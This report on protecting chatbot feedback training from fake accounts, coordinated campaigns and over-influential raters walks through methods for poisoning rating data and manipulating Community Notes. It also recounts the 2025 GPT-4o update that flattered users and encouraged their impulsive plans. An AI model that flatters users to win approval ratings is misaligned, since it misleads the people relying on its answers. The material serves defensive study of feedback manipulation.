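Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified logins, a check for people whose votes always help the same model, and limits on how many comparisons someone can skip. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight to counter the Hungarian kind of attack.

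An attacker rating a chatbot's answers already knows which product wrote them and doesn't need a classifier to identify it, which makes the chatbot developer's job harder. But the attacker has no public ranking to check whether the fake ratings are working.

### Checking that each account is a different person

Proof of personhood is a check that every account belongs to a different person. The simplest kind requires something each person has only one of, such as a passport. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) rejects this for recommendation systems because it raises privacy concerns and scares users away. The paper also explains that easier checks fail because attackers can get cheap phone accounts and can copy a CAPTCHA onto their own website, where visitors solve it for them.

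Identity checks pose a greater privacy risk for a chatbot's users than for a film-rating site's. A thumbs-down may be attached to a conversation about an illness or a divorce, and a passport check could link that conversation to a name. People who know this may ask different questions or stop giving feedback, which would change the data even without attackers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues expect that requiring logins could affect Chatbot Arena in this way.

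The developer only needs to know that a person has no other account, not who they are. A separate organization could check a person's passport once and issue a cryptographic credential that generates one fixed code for each service. If two accounts used the same code, the developer would know they belonged to one person, but couldn't learn that person's name or match the code to one used elsewhere. This protects privacy far better than uploading a passport to the chatbot company, but it still requires trust in the organization that issues the credentials, and it excludes people without documents.

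People could also lend or sell their credentials. The price of an account in the formula would then be whatever it costs to persuade a real person to do so. If that were $5 per person, reversing the default in the running example with a cap of 10 would cost $505 instead of about $8.

A developer can limit the combined weight of unverified accounts instead of requiring everyone to prove who they are. Suppose verified people prefer short answers 55% of the time, and all unverified accounts together get at most 5% of the weight. Even if every unverified account is fake and always picks long answers, short answers still win by 52% to 48%. But honest unverified users share that 5% with the fakes, so they would have almost no say if nearly all unverified accounts were fake.

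### Limits drawn from friendships

An attacker can create accounts more easily than friendships with real people. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) therefore uses friendships on review sites such as Yelp to limit the total weight of one person's accounts.

They first show why such a system can't completely remove the benefit of extra accounts. Suppose Vera is friends with Tom and Uma, and all three have rated the same restaurant. The site can't tell whether Vera is a real person or a second account belonging to Tom or Uma. If a second account must never add weight, Tom and Vera together can't count for more than Tom alone, so Vera has to count for nothing. The same reasoning applies to anyone connected to the rest of the network through more than one friend, which in practice is almost everyone.

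Iolaus therefore allows some benefit but caps it. It treats friendships as pipes that each carry at most one unit of weight, and calculates how much weight can flow from each rater to the person reading the reviews. When many raters' weights pass through the same friendship, the system scales them down to fit. If an attacker has three friendships with real people, at most three units can get through, whether the attacker has one account or 200. With 200 accounts, the average weight would be at most 0.015 units each.

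In simulated attacks on a network of 1.1 million YouTube users, fake accounts had less influence under Iolaus than under an earlier system called SumUp. On real reviews of Boston businesses, Iolaus's scores agreed closely with Yelp's.

Iolaus also replaces each rating with its rank among all the ratings that account has given, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an account has rated only one business, that rating always becomes 0.5, however many stars it gave. A fake account therefore has to rate other businesses lower before it can push one up, which takes more work.

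This approach doesn't suit chatbots well. Most chatbot users have no list of friends on the service, and importing one from elsewhere would reveal their relationships. The approach can also give popular people more weight than solitary ones. In one of Molavi Kakhki and colleagues' examples, four honest raters get weights of 1.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 purely because of their places in the network. Iolaus also calculates a separate score for each reader, but a shared model needs one set of weights for everyone.

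Friendships may also give too little protection when few people rate. Yu and colleagues give the example of a network where everyone has ten friends and 1% of honest users vote on a story. An attacker who takes over 0.1% of the honest accounts gets enough friendships to support as many fake accounts as there are honest voters, even if each friendship supports only one.

### Influence earned by accuracy

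A developer can also let each account earn influence. Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter does this for a system that predicts whether a particular person, called the target, will like something. It works as follows:

1. Every account starts with a balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage the developer will accept.
2. When an account rates an item, the system works out how that rating would change its prediction. It makes only as much of the change as the balance could cover if the rating proved misleading.
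3. When the target later rates the item, the system compares the prediction's error just before and just after the account's rating.
4. If the rating reduced the error, the system adds the improvement to the account's balance. If the rating increased the error, the system subtracts the difference.

An account can therefore do at most c/n more harm than the good it has already done, so n fake accounts can't do more than c in net damage.

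For example, if n is 200 and c is 2, each account starts with a balance of 0.01. Predictions run from 0 (the target will dislike the item) to 1 (the target will like it), and the error is the squared distance from the truth. One simple way to carry out step 2 is to multiply the change a rating would normally make by the account's balance. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 and a thumbs-up would normally raise it to 0.9. With a balance of 0.01, the prediction moves 1% of the way, to 0.504. If the target likes the item, the squared error falls from 0.250 to 0.246, and the balance grows to 0.014. If the target dislikes it, the balance shrinks to 0.006.

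After 15 successes like this, the balance passes 1 and the account's ratings count in full. An attacker with 200 accounts can do no more net damage than two completely wrong predictions. The system rewards accounts for adding new information. Copying or repeating earlier ratings earns very little, because those ratings have already moved the prediction.

This protection also makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater, added up over all their ratings, is at most proportional to log(n/c), which grows slowly as n/c increases. In the example, withstanding ten times as many fake accounts means starting each account with 0.001, and an honest rater then needs 22 successes instead of 15.

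But the loss falls mainly on people who give few ratings. If every rating were as helpful as those in the example, an ordinary person's 10 ratings would count as only 0.7 of a full rating, while the heavy rater's 2,000 would count as 1,988. The heavy rater would have nearly 3,000 times an ordinary person's weight, compared with 200 times under the proportional rule. A developer who used the Influence Limiter to stop fake accounts would need another rule to stop heavy raters from dominating.

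Resnick and Sami prove that any system that limits the damage from n fake accounts to c must, in the worst case, discard information proportional to log(n/c) from every honest rater. Their proof uses fake accounts that guess at random. Out of 1,024 such accounts, about one will get ten yes-or-no ratings right in a row by luck, and out of a million, about one will get 20 right. The more fake accounts there may be, the longer an honest rater's record has to be before the system can tell it from a lucky guesser's. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, no record is long enough, and a safe system has to ignore everyone. The developer therefore still needs some check on identity, at least to limit the number of fake accounts.

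DSybil is only an apparent exception to this. Yu and colleagues write that it can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but the number of bad recommendations it may make grows with the logarithm of M, the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. To limit M, DSybil makes voters' computers solve puzzles once an item has an enormous number of votes.

DSybil gives each user a separate set of trusted voters. When a user likes a recommended story, the system assigns more trust to the people who voted for it, unless the user was already getting enough help from trusted voters. That exception gives fake accounts fewer chances to gain trust by voting for obviously good stories. In tests with data from the news site Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad even when each story had 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure was about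 4% for people who had used the system for a month before the attack began.

DSybil's guarantee is strong only if a small number of honest people have together voted for most of the good stories, as they had on Digg, so strictly capping everyone's votes would weaken it. DSybil also needs feedback from each person it serves, and Molavi Kakhki and colleagues point out that only 15% of the Yelp users in their data had written more than five reviews.

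Earned influence suits the pharmacist, whose later corrections would count for more once the first 15 or so had proved right. But someone could earn influence with correct ratings about recipes and use it to get one false dose accepted. The Influence Limiter would allow this because it accounts for prediction errors but not their consequences. A developer should therefore track influence separately for each subject and check every correction that could hurt someone.

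In language model training, few people rate the same answer, so step 3 often has nothing to compare with, and the developer would have to use ratings of similar answers. The method also measures only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that a rating can distort later predictions too, and these indirect effects could be large in a language model.

### When nobody can show who was right

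The Influence Limiter treats the target's later rating as the truth. That is reasonable when the system chooses films for the target, because the target decides what they like. A shared model has no single target. If the developer uses other people's later ratings instead, raters gain influence by predicting what most people will choose. In the running example, an honest fan of long answers would be wrong 55% of the time and would gradually lose influence, even though preferring long answers is not a mistake.

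The effect is worse on contested values. If most raters like answers that favor one side of the abortion debate, people on that side would build up larger balances and have more influence over the next answer. The system would record the minority's disagreement as error. Using ratings from the developer's own staff as the target would avoid this, but raters would gain influence by agreeing with the company. That fits what Coyne calls extension, where raters stand in for the designers, but it defeats the purpose if people are asked because they are entitled to a say.

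Christiano (2014) shows in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* that earned trust doesn't have to favor the majority. The method learns which pairs of users, or which users and items, should interact. Every group of honest users does nearly as well as if its members had known one another from the start and ignored everyone else. This holds for all such groups at once, so people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones can both rely on others who share their taste. Each dishonest account adds to the possible loss, so this method can't withstand unlimited fake accounts either.

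This works well for personal settings, but the developer can't use it to choose a shared default, which has to be the same for both groups. That choice requires counting people, and the developer can make fake accounts less useful by inviting users at random instead of counting whoever volunteers. Suppose a product has a million users, of whom 1,000 rate answers, and an attacker adds 200 accounts. The attacker controls 16.7% of the accounts that volunteer but only 0.02% of all accounts. If the developer invites 10,000 accounts at random and a tenth of the honest users reply, about two of the roughly 1,000 replies will come from the attacker. To supply 16.7% of the replies, the attacker would need about 20,000 accounts instead of 200.

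## Handling campaigns by many real people

Identity checks stop one person from posing as many, but they don't stop brigading, in which many real people act together to push a rating system in one direction. In the running example, 101 people who always choose long answers can reverse the default even when everyone has equal weight, and a single post on a busy forum could recruit them. Each recruit has one account, a valid passport and only a few ratings, so no cap or proof of personhood would affect them. Bounded influence doesn't solve the problem either, because a larger group can still move a score further.

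### Chatbots that learned from the public

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologized and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and that some of these repetitions were shockingly hateful. Those posts came from a badly chosen feature, so they are poor evidence of what hostile feedback does to a model's weights, although people often say that a crowd taught Tay to hate.

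Meta was more careful with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to US adults in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site asked for a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". Meta planned to use this feedback to train later versions rather than the live model, which left time to filter out hostile users.

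In a sample of the conversations, paid workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to learn from users like these. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labeled by simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

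To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts. They then tried removing every label that differed from the prediction, removing every user whose labels differed too often, and doing both. The table shows how often the final model was wrong.

| Method | No trolls | Half trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
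|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A user's whole record is better evidence of trolling than any one label. Suppose the predictions are wrong 20% of the time. A helper will disagree with about two predictions in ten and a troll with about seven. One disagreement could come from either, but a user who disagrees with seven predictions in ten is probably a troll. Removing whole users still did worse than removing single labels, because it also discarded the labels that trolls got right. Doing both worked best because it removed the worst users and then the remaining users' doubtful labels.

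All of these filters failed against "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest the filters failed partly because the data contained no correctly labeled messages of that kind. Without such messages, the predictions could not show that the trolls' labels were wrong, and filtering made the model worse. A campaign on a subject that nobody else rates would create the same problem.

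The experiment was small, and its trolls did not coordinate. Considering a user's other messages also helped to identify bad ones in a check on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3. Meta later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations and feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that human judges rated it above BlenderBot 3, though problems remained. Learning from the public can therefore work even when some users are trolls, but a filter that treats disagreement as a sign of trolling will also remove honest people with unusual views.

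### Discounting people who rate alike

A developer can instead look for people whose ratings are correlated. The formula for one person's repeated ratings also applies to a group whose members share a leaning, with ρ now measuring how alike different members' ratings are. If 500 people give one rating each and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 2 independent people, so the developer would multiply each rating's weight by about 0.004. At the same ρ, the 101 recruits in the running example would also count as about 2 people, far too few to reverse the default.

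Many ratings based on the same unchecked claim should count as little more than one if they are used as evidence. Suppose 500 people read a post claiming that a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, and all press thumbs-down without checking the dose. The developer has learned of one claim, and the other 499 clicks add almost no evidence for it.

People can agree because they are right. If 500 pharmacists each looked up the dose of the same drug, their ratings would match almost perfectly, and discounting them for agreeing would throw away excellent evidence. The discount should depend on how closely people's errors match. A developer can estimate this by checking whether the same people tend to make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

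If the ratings are votes, the discount is hard to defend. No election counts the 500 members of a club as two people because they vote alike. Because the formula levels off, five million people with the same correlation would still count as two. Communities that share a faith, a language or an illness would probably lose the most, since their members have more in common than strangers do. So a developer who consults people because they are entitled to a say can't use this discount, however well it stops campaigns.

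The discount also needs data that a chatbot developer may not have. To measure whether two people rate alike, the developer needs many answers that both have rated, or at least ratings from each of them on many similar answers. If a group forms for a single campaign, its members have no shared history for the developer to detect.

### Requiring agreement from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), handles campaigns differently. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. The system, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, at first accepted any note that at least 84% of its raters found helpful. A group could meet that threshold by turning up in large enough numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which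 requires support from people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall mean, i(u) is how generous rater u is, and i(n) is how helpful note n is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint f(u) by the note's viewpoint f(n), so it is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The system estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, without being given anyone's politics, by making the predictions as accurate as possible while penalizing large values. X shows a note to the public only if i(n) is at least 0.40.

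The penalties stop a one-sided crowd from raising a note's helpfulness score, i(n), by much. In the 2022 version, the penalty on i(n) is five times the penalty on the viewpoint numbers, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint where possible. Suppose μ and i(u) add up to 0.4 for every rater, and raters have a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. If 100 people from one side all rate a note 1, each rating is 0.6 above that sum. The model attributes about 0.49 of this to shared viewpoint and only 0.10 to the note's helpfulness. But when people from the other side also like the note, viewpoint can't explain the support from both sides, because any value of f(n) that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other.

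| Who rates the note | Share rating it helpful | Helpfulness i(n) | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.10 | No |
| 10,000 from one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.10 | No |
| 100 from one side helpful, 10 from the other not helpful | 91% | 0.09 | No |
| 100 from one side and 10 from the other, all helpful | 100% | 0.42 | Yes |
| 10 from each side, all helpful | 100% | 0.52 | Yes |

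In this example, adding 9,900 supporters from the same side changes nothing, while adding ten from the other side is enough to publish the note. The old 84% rule would have accepted all five notes. (The real system also re-estimates the raters' numbers and ignores people whose ratings often differ from the final result.)

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In one, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the figure was 22%. They used that survey to choose the model, so the 41% is probably too high. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the figure was 26%. In live experiments, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design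 for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a later study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. These results are good evidence that the notes are useful, but the studies didn't test how well the system resists organized groups.

### Blocking and faking agreement

When a note requires agreement, blocking it is easier than getting it approved, because a group can stop it by withholding support. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative Party tweets. The accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the tweets they protected, and notes on 84 tweets disappeared at an unusually high rate. Nobody has established who or how many people ran the accounts. The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, cited a message on the chat server of Kamala Harris's presidential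 campaign when it alleged that campaign volunteers were organizing to block notes they disliked.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the danger by running X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When about 12% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, every published note was unhelpful. Below that level, the system removed most of the hostile raters because it filters out people who often disagree with the outcome. Above it, they changed the outcome and so appeared accurate. Coordinated groups of 5% to 20% of raters could also suppress the notes they targeted. Even with only honest raters, the simulated system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in realistic conditions. Twelve percent of all raters would be an enormous campaign on X, but a campaign against a few notes only needs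 to be large compared with the number of people rating those notes.

Groups can also fake agreement. In *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford and X found that a small coordinated group could have pushed up to about a tenth of below-median notes over the threshold. This was a simulation of the core model alone, and X adds several safeguards to it:

- It looks for people whose ratings are suspiciously alike, and may ignore their ratings entirely. This is a harsher version of the discount for correlated groups.
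- It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too far, the note has to collect more ratings.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.
- It recalculates the score using only ratings that it asked people for, and blocks the note if this score is much lower.

The last safeguard, random sampling of raters, which X added as a result of the study, is probably the most useful against campaigns by real people. It works for the same reason that random invitations work against fake accounts, which is that a campaign can't choose whom X asks. If X asks a random 1% of raters, the campaign needs about 100 times as many people. Unlike the discount for correlated groups, sampling doesn't penalize anyone for agreeing. If a view is common among raters, it will be common in the sample too.

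Another proposal is to give more weight to raters who judge notes well. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) estimates each rater's quality along with the model's other parameters. On 45 million real ratings, this method matched the existing model's accuracy on heavily rated notes with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. It also reduced the effect of simulated attacks. It could still misjudge raters if a campaign were large enough to change what counts as a good note, as in Truong and colleagues' simulation.

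### Community Notes in 2026

The agreement rule has spread to Meta, TikTok and YouTube. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote since Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that the notes corrected politicians, though the amateurs who wrote them worked differently from professional fact-checkers.

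Most Community Notes on X never get a decision. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% are waiting for more ratings, about the same share as three years ago. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program at X, found that more than half of the waiting notes have fewer than the ten ratings they effectively need.

AI now writes many of the notes. According to DiResta, six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all notes rated helpful in September 2026. Only about 9% of their notes earned that rating, a similar share to other leading AI writers, but the accounts had drafted about 240,000 notes in June. People still decide which notes appear, but limiting the influence of raters doesn't limit an organization that dominates what they are asked to rate. A chatbot company has even more control over what people rate, because its models write nearly every answer that users judge.

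Agreement is also hard to get on the most partisan subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and fact-checkers quickly covered the story. People and AI systems both submitted notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. If a developer required agreement before correcting a falsehood, the people who believe it could together block the correction.

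The rule fits better when a developer is choosing a default on a contested topic. If people on both sides of the abortion debate prefer the same way of presenting it, that presentation is a good candidate for the default. But few people rate the same chatbot answer, so the developer would have to score types of answer instead, such as those that present both sides. X's model also places viewpoints on a single dimension, which usually corresponds to politics, whereas chatbot users may disagree mainly about length or tone. And when people don't agree, X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot still has to respond. If the chatbot keeps its existing behavior until both sides agree on a change, the rule favors whatever the company chose first.

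### Reviewing sudden surges

Campaigns often produce a burst of ratings. If a subject usually gets 20 ratings a day, arriving independently, the daily count will typically vary by about 4 or 5, so 500 extra ratings in one day would be unmistakable. An organizer could spread them over 60 days, adding only about 8 a day, which would look like ordinary variation. But the 60-day total would then be 1,700, well above the expected 1,200, give or take about 35. Counting ratings over a day, a week and several months therefore helps detect both kinds of campaign. Real traffic also rises and falls with the news, so the threshold for an alert should be higher than this calculation suggests.

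Steam, an online store for computer games, has used surge detection since 2019. Players sometimes flood a game with negative reviews, often because of something its publisher has done. Valve, which runs Steam, built a tool that alerts its staff to unusual review activity. If the staff decide that the reviews are mainly about something other than the game, they leave the reviews on the site but exclude every review from that period from the game's overall score. Valve did this when players posted negative reviews of older Borderlands games because the publisher had agreed to sell the next one through a rival store first.

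Excluding a whole period also removes the honest reviews posted during it, and somebody has to decide which complaints are relevant. Valve acknowledged that some players care about copy-protection software, but it treated complaints about it as off-topic because most players care less. This made the score more useful to the typical buyer and less useful to the players who do care.

A surge of feedback about a chatbot often means that something has broken. When an OpenAI update made GPT‑4o flatter its users, many people complained within days, and their complaints were justified. Automatically discarding surges would have removed some of the most useful feedback OpenAI received that year. Developers should instead wait to train on the ratings from a surge until someone has read a sample and found out what changed. Waiting also gives other people time to respond. X similarly collects more ratings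 during a stabilization period before giving a provisionally helpful Community Note its final status.

### When a minority organizes

The hardest case is a small group with a real grievance. Suppose a chatbot refers to an ethnic minority by a name that its members consider an insult, and most other users don't know it is offensive. The group has 2,000 members among the chatbot's million users. Its association asks them all to give a thumbs-down whenever they see the word, and 500 do so in the same week.

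Every defense in this section would work against this group. A troll filter would flag their ratings for contradicting everyone else's. The discount for correlated groups would reduce their combined weight to that of about two people. A rule requiring agreement would hold back their feedback until users who see nothing wrong supported it, and a surge detector would set their ratings aside. Random sampling wouldn't help them either, because only about two in every thousand people invited would belong to the group.

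There is a strong argument for counting ratings from a campaign of real people in full. Small groups have long had to organize to be heard, through petitions and strikes for example. The majority doesn't need to organize because the model already speaks the way they expect. People who object to an insult also know more about it than people who don't. If the developer discounts their ratings because they acted together, they have no effective way to complain, since separate complaints would go unnoticed.

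The argument against letting campaigns shift the model is that their size reflects how well a group is organized rather than how much it has been harmed. A group with a mailing list and free time would have more influence than a worse-treated group with neither. An association may not speak for its members, some of whom may use the disputed name themselves. If campaigns worked, opponents would start their own, and the model would shift toward whichever side had recruited more people that month. A hostile group could also present its campaign as a grievance, and the pattern of ratings alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

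The objections are convincing reasons not to let the campaign change the model directly, but they don't justify ignoring it. The developer can use the number of complaints to decide how soon to investigate, and the reasons behind them to decide what to do. One person with good evidence should also be able to prompt a review, since some groups are too small or too poor to campaign.

In this case, the developer could check how the group refers to itself in its own publications and ask a range of its members, including people outside the association. Whether a word insults them depends mainly on their standards, so the opinions of the other 998,000 users are not a reason to keep it. The developer would need volunteers or an outside organization to reach members, because guessing users' ethnicity from their conversations would be a serious invasion of privacy.

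This gives the company's reviewers a lot of power, and the group may have no reason to trust them. If the company published its decision with the reasons and allowed an appeal to someone outside the company, it would be harder to dismiss a valid complaint quietly. These steps wouldn't settle a case where the group's members disagreed about the name. The company could then have the model use whichever word each user uses, and a more neutral description when the user hasn't used one.

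A demand that affects other people's interests needs a different process. If the same association wanted the chatbot to take its side in a land dispute with a neighboring group, its members' agreement would show what they want, but it wouldn't entitle them to decide what the neighbors are told. Five hundred thumbs-downs would still be a good reason for the developer to start a review, in which it would have to check the factual claims and consult both groups about how to present the rest.

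## Testing the trained model and finding what per-person limits miss

Even if a developer sets a sensible per-person limit, checks identities and reviews campaigns, a few people can still change the model too much. Only testing the trained model can show whether this has happened. The most direct test is to train the model again without some people's feedback.

### Training again without the busiest raters

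Removing people one at a time would mean training 1,001 models in the running example and millions for a real product. Starting with the raters most likely to matter requires fewer. The developer trains one model on all the feedback and another without the most active 1% of people, then gives both the same questions.

The second model also has less data, because those ten people supplied 2,090 of the 12,000 ratings. Training a third model after dropping 2,090 ratings at random shows how much of the difference comes from having less data. Two training runs on identical data also give slightly different models if the ratings come in a different order, and repeating each run a few times shows how large those differences are. A company that can't afford this with its main model can use a small one, or the reward model alone.

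The test also needs enough questions. If each model gives long answers to about half of 1,000 questions, chance can easily produce a 4-point gap between them. A test of that size can still detect the heavy rater's effect under the proportional rule, where their ratings raise the share of choices for long answers from 45% to 54%. Under a cap of 50, their ratings raise it by only 0.3 points, which even 10,000 questions probably wouldn't reveal, but an effect that small does no harm on a common subject like answer length.

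### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a rating by using only the model that the developer has already trained. The formula is

influence of rating i on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(i)

Here f is any number the developer cares about, such as the gap between the scores of a long and a short answer. The gradient ∇ℓ(i) gives the direction and strength of rating i's push on the weights. The Hessian H describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse converts this push into a change in the weights, which is larger where the loss is flatter. Multiplying by ∇f then gives the change in f. Removing all of a person's ratings changes f by about −1/N times the sum of those ratings' influences, where N is the total number of ratings.

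In the running example, the reward model learns only the gap between the scores of long and short answers. With all 12,000 ratings, long answers win 54.2% of the time and the gap is 0.167. Each of the heavy rater's choices has a gradient of −0.458 and H is 0.248, so each has an influence of 1.85. Removing all 2,000 should change the gap by −(2,000/12,000) × 1.85 = −0.308, and long answers would then win 46.5% of the time. Retraining would give 45%. The estimate is right that the heavy rater reversed the default, but it slightly understates their effect because the formula is exact only for tiny changes, and removing a sixth of the ratings gives the others noticeably more weight.

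A language model has too many weights for anyone to compute H exactly, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use an approximation and compress each rating's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 ratings took 11 hours on their reward model, and computing the influences then took 92 seconds.

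To test the method, researchers took a set of 15,000 comparisons and reversed 6.6% of the choices to favor longer answers in one version and 4.2% to favor flattering answers in another. They then estimated how much each choice worsened the reward model's predictions on a small set of trusted examples. A reversed choice looked more harmful than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for other statistical methods and 50% for guessing. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but when they came from a different dataset, the figure was only 62%.

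The method also found errors that nobody had planted. People checked the 100 original choices that it ranked as most harmful and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. They judged 38 of the top 100 correct, so a developer who automatically deleted flagged choices would lose many correct ones.

Min and colleagues looked for biased ratings in these experiments, not biased people. Adding up the influences of everything one person has rated should give a steadier estimate, though they did not test this. What counts as bias also depends on the trusted examples. If they all favor short answers, someone who sincerely prefers long ones will look harmful. A developer who only wants to know how far someone moved the model should therefore measure a behavior, such as answer length, instead of error on a trusted set.

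*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also calls the approach promising for filtering ratings, but warns that it takes a lot of computation even at small scale. The estimates are most useful for choosing whose feedback to remove in a retraining test. Huang, Shen and colleagues similarly used a fast estimate to find the decisive leaderboard votes, then checked it by recomputing the ranking.

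### Planting a heavy rater

Removing real people's ratings from the training data shows only how those people have already affected the model. To learn what a future heavy rater could do, the developer can add ratings from a simulated one. The simulated rater should have a harmless preference that is easy to measure, such as always preferring answers that end with a proverb. The developer trains separate test models with 0, 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 of these ratings and counts how many of each model's answers end with a proverb. If a cap of 50 ratings per person works, the count should stop rising at 50 ratings.

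Testers can spread the same 2,000 ratings over 200 accounts to test the identity checks, or concentrate them on one rare subject to test the limits for each subject. The rare subject is the harder case. Hilel and colleagues found that a little hostile feedback could plant a claim that other users' ratings did not contradict.

The developer should also plant a pharmacist who submits 200 correct drug doses. If the final model still gives the wrong doses, the limit is too strict or the review process isn't working. Without a test like this, the developer would only find reasons to tighten the limits.

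Rare subjects need their own test questions. If one request in 10,000 concerns Latin verse, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests will include about one on that subject, and a complete change in how the model handles Latin verse would barely affect the average score. The developer can use the concentration figures for each subject to choose which subjects need a separate test.

### Comparing two weighting rules

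To compare two weighting rules, a developer trains one model with each rule, using the same starting point, feedback and number of steps. Both models then answer questions from people whose feedback the developer left out of training. The developer reports the results for light and heavy raters separately, because a rule that pleases heavy raters a lot and light raters slightly less can look good on average.

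A live test should also measure things that the training didn't reward. In Han and colleagues' tests at Meta, the version that received 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness. A version trained with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more and scored 4% lower. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company that counted only hearts would have chosen the version that was worst on the other measures.

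A significance test has to treat people, not messages, as the independent units. Han and colleagues assigned users to the versions at random but analyzed a million prompts per version as if they were unrelated. On that basis, the 9.7% rise was just significant, with a 3.4% probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large. But if each person sent ten prompts, a within-person correlation of only 0.02 would make the result insignificant. The 28% rise is much stronger evidence, since it would still be significant even if the data were equivalent to only an eighth as many independent prompts. A simple remedy is to calculate a rate for each person and compare those rates.

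### Fixing the rollback rule in advance

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down which ones would lead them to stop a release or restore the old model. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a bad result when users seem happy. The thresholds below are examples, and the right ones depend on how much results vary between identical training runs.

| Test | Comparison | Example of a trigger |
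|---|---|---|
| Remove the busiest 1% | With and without them, allowing for lost data | A default reverses, or a behavior shifts by more than 2 points |
| Planted rater | 50 ratings against 2,000 | The larger number has a measurably larger effect |
| Rare subjects | Old and new model on each subject's own questions | A new error that could hurt someone |
| Flattery | Agreement with false claims | Any increase larger than chance would explain |
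| Live release | Complaints per user | Twice the usual rate for a day |

The developer also has to keep the old version ready and name someone with the authority to restore it. If acting on the trigger took a week of meetings, the faulty model would stay in use for that week.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI lacked such a trigger for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included changes to memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

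The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests before release, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the update in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

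The live tests were poorly suited to catching this problem. They measured thumbs-ups, side-by-side choices and how much people used the product. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups tends to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers provided more independent evidence because they compared the model's behavior with OpenAI's published principles.

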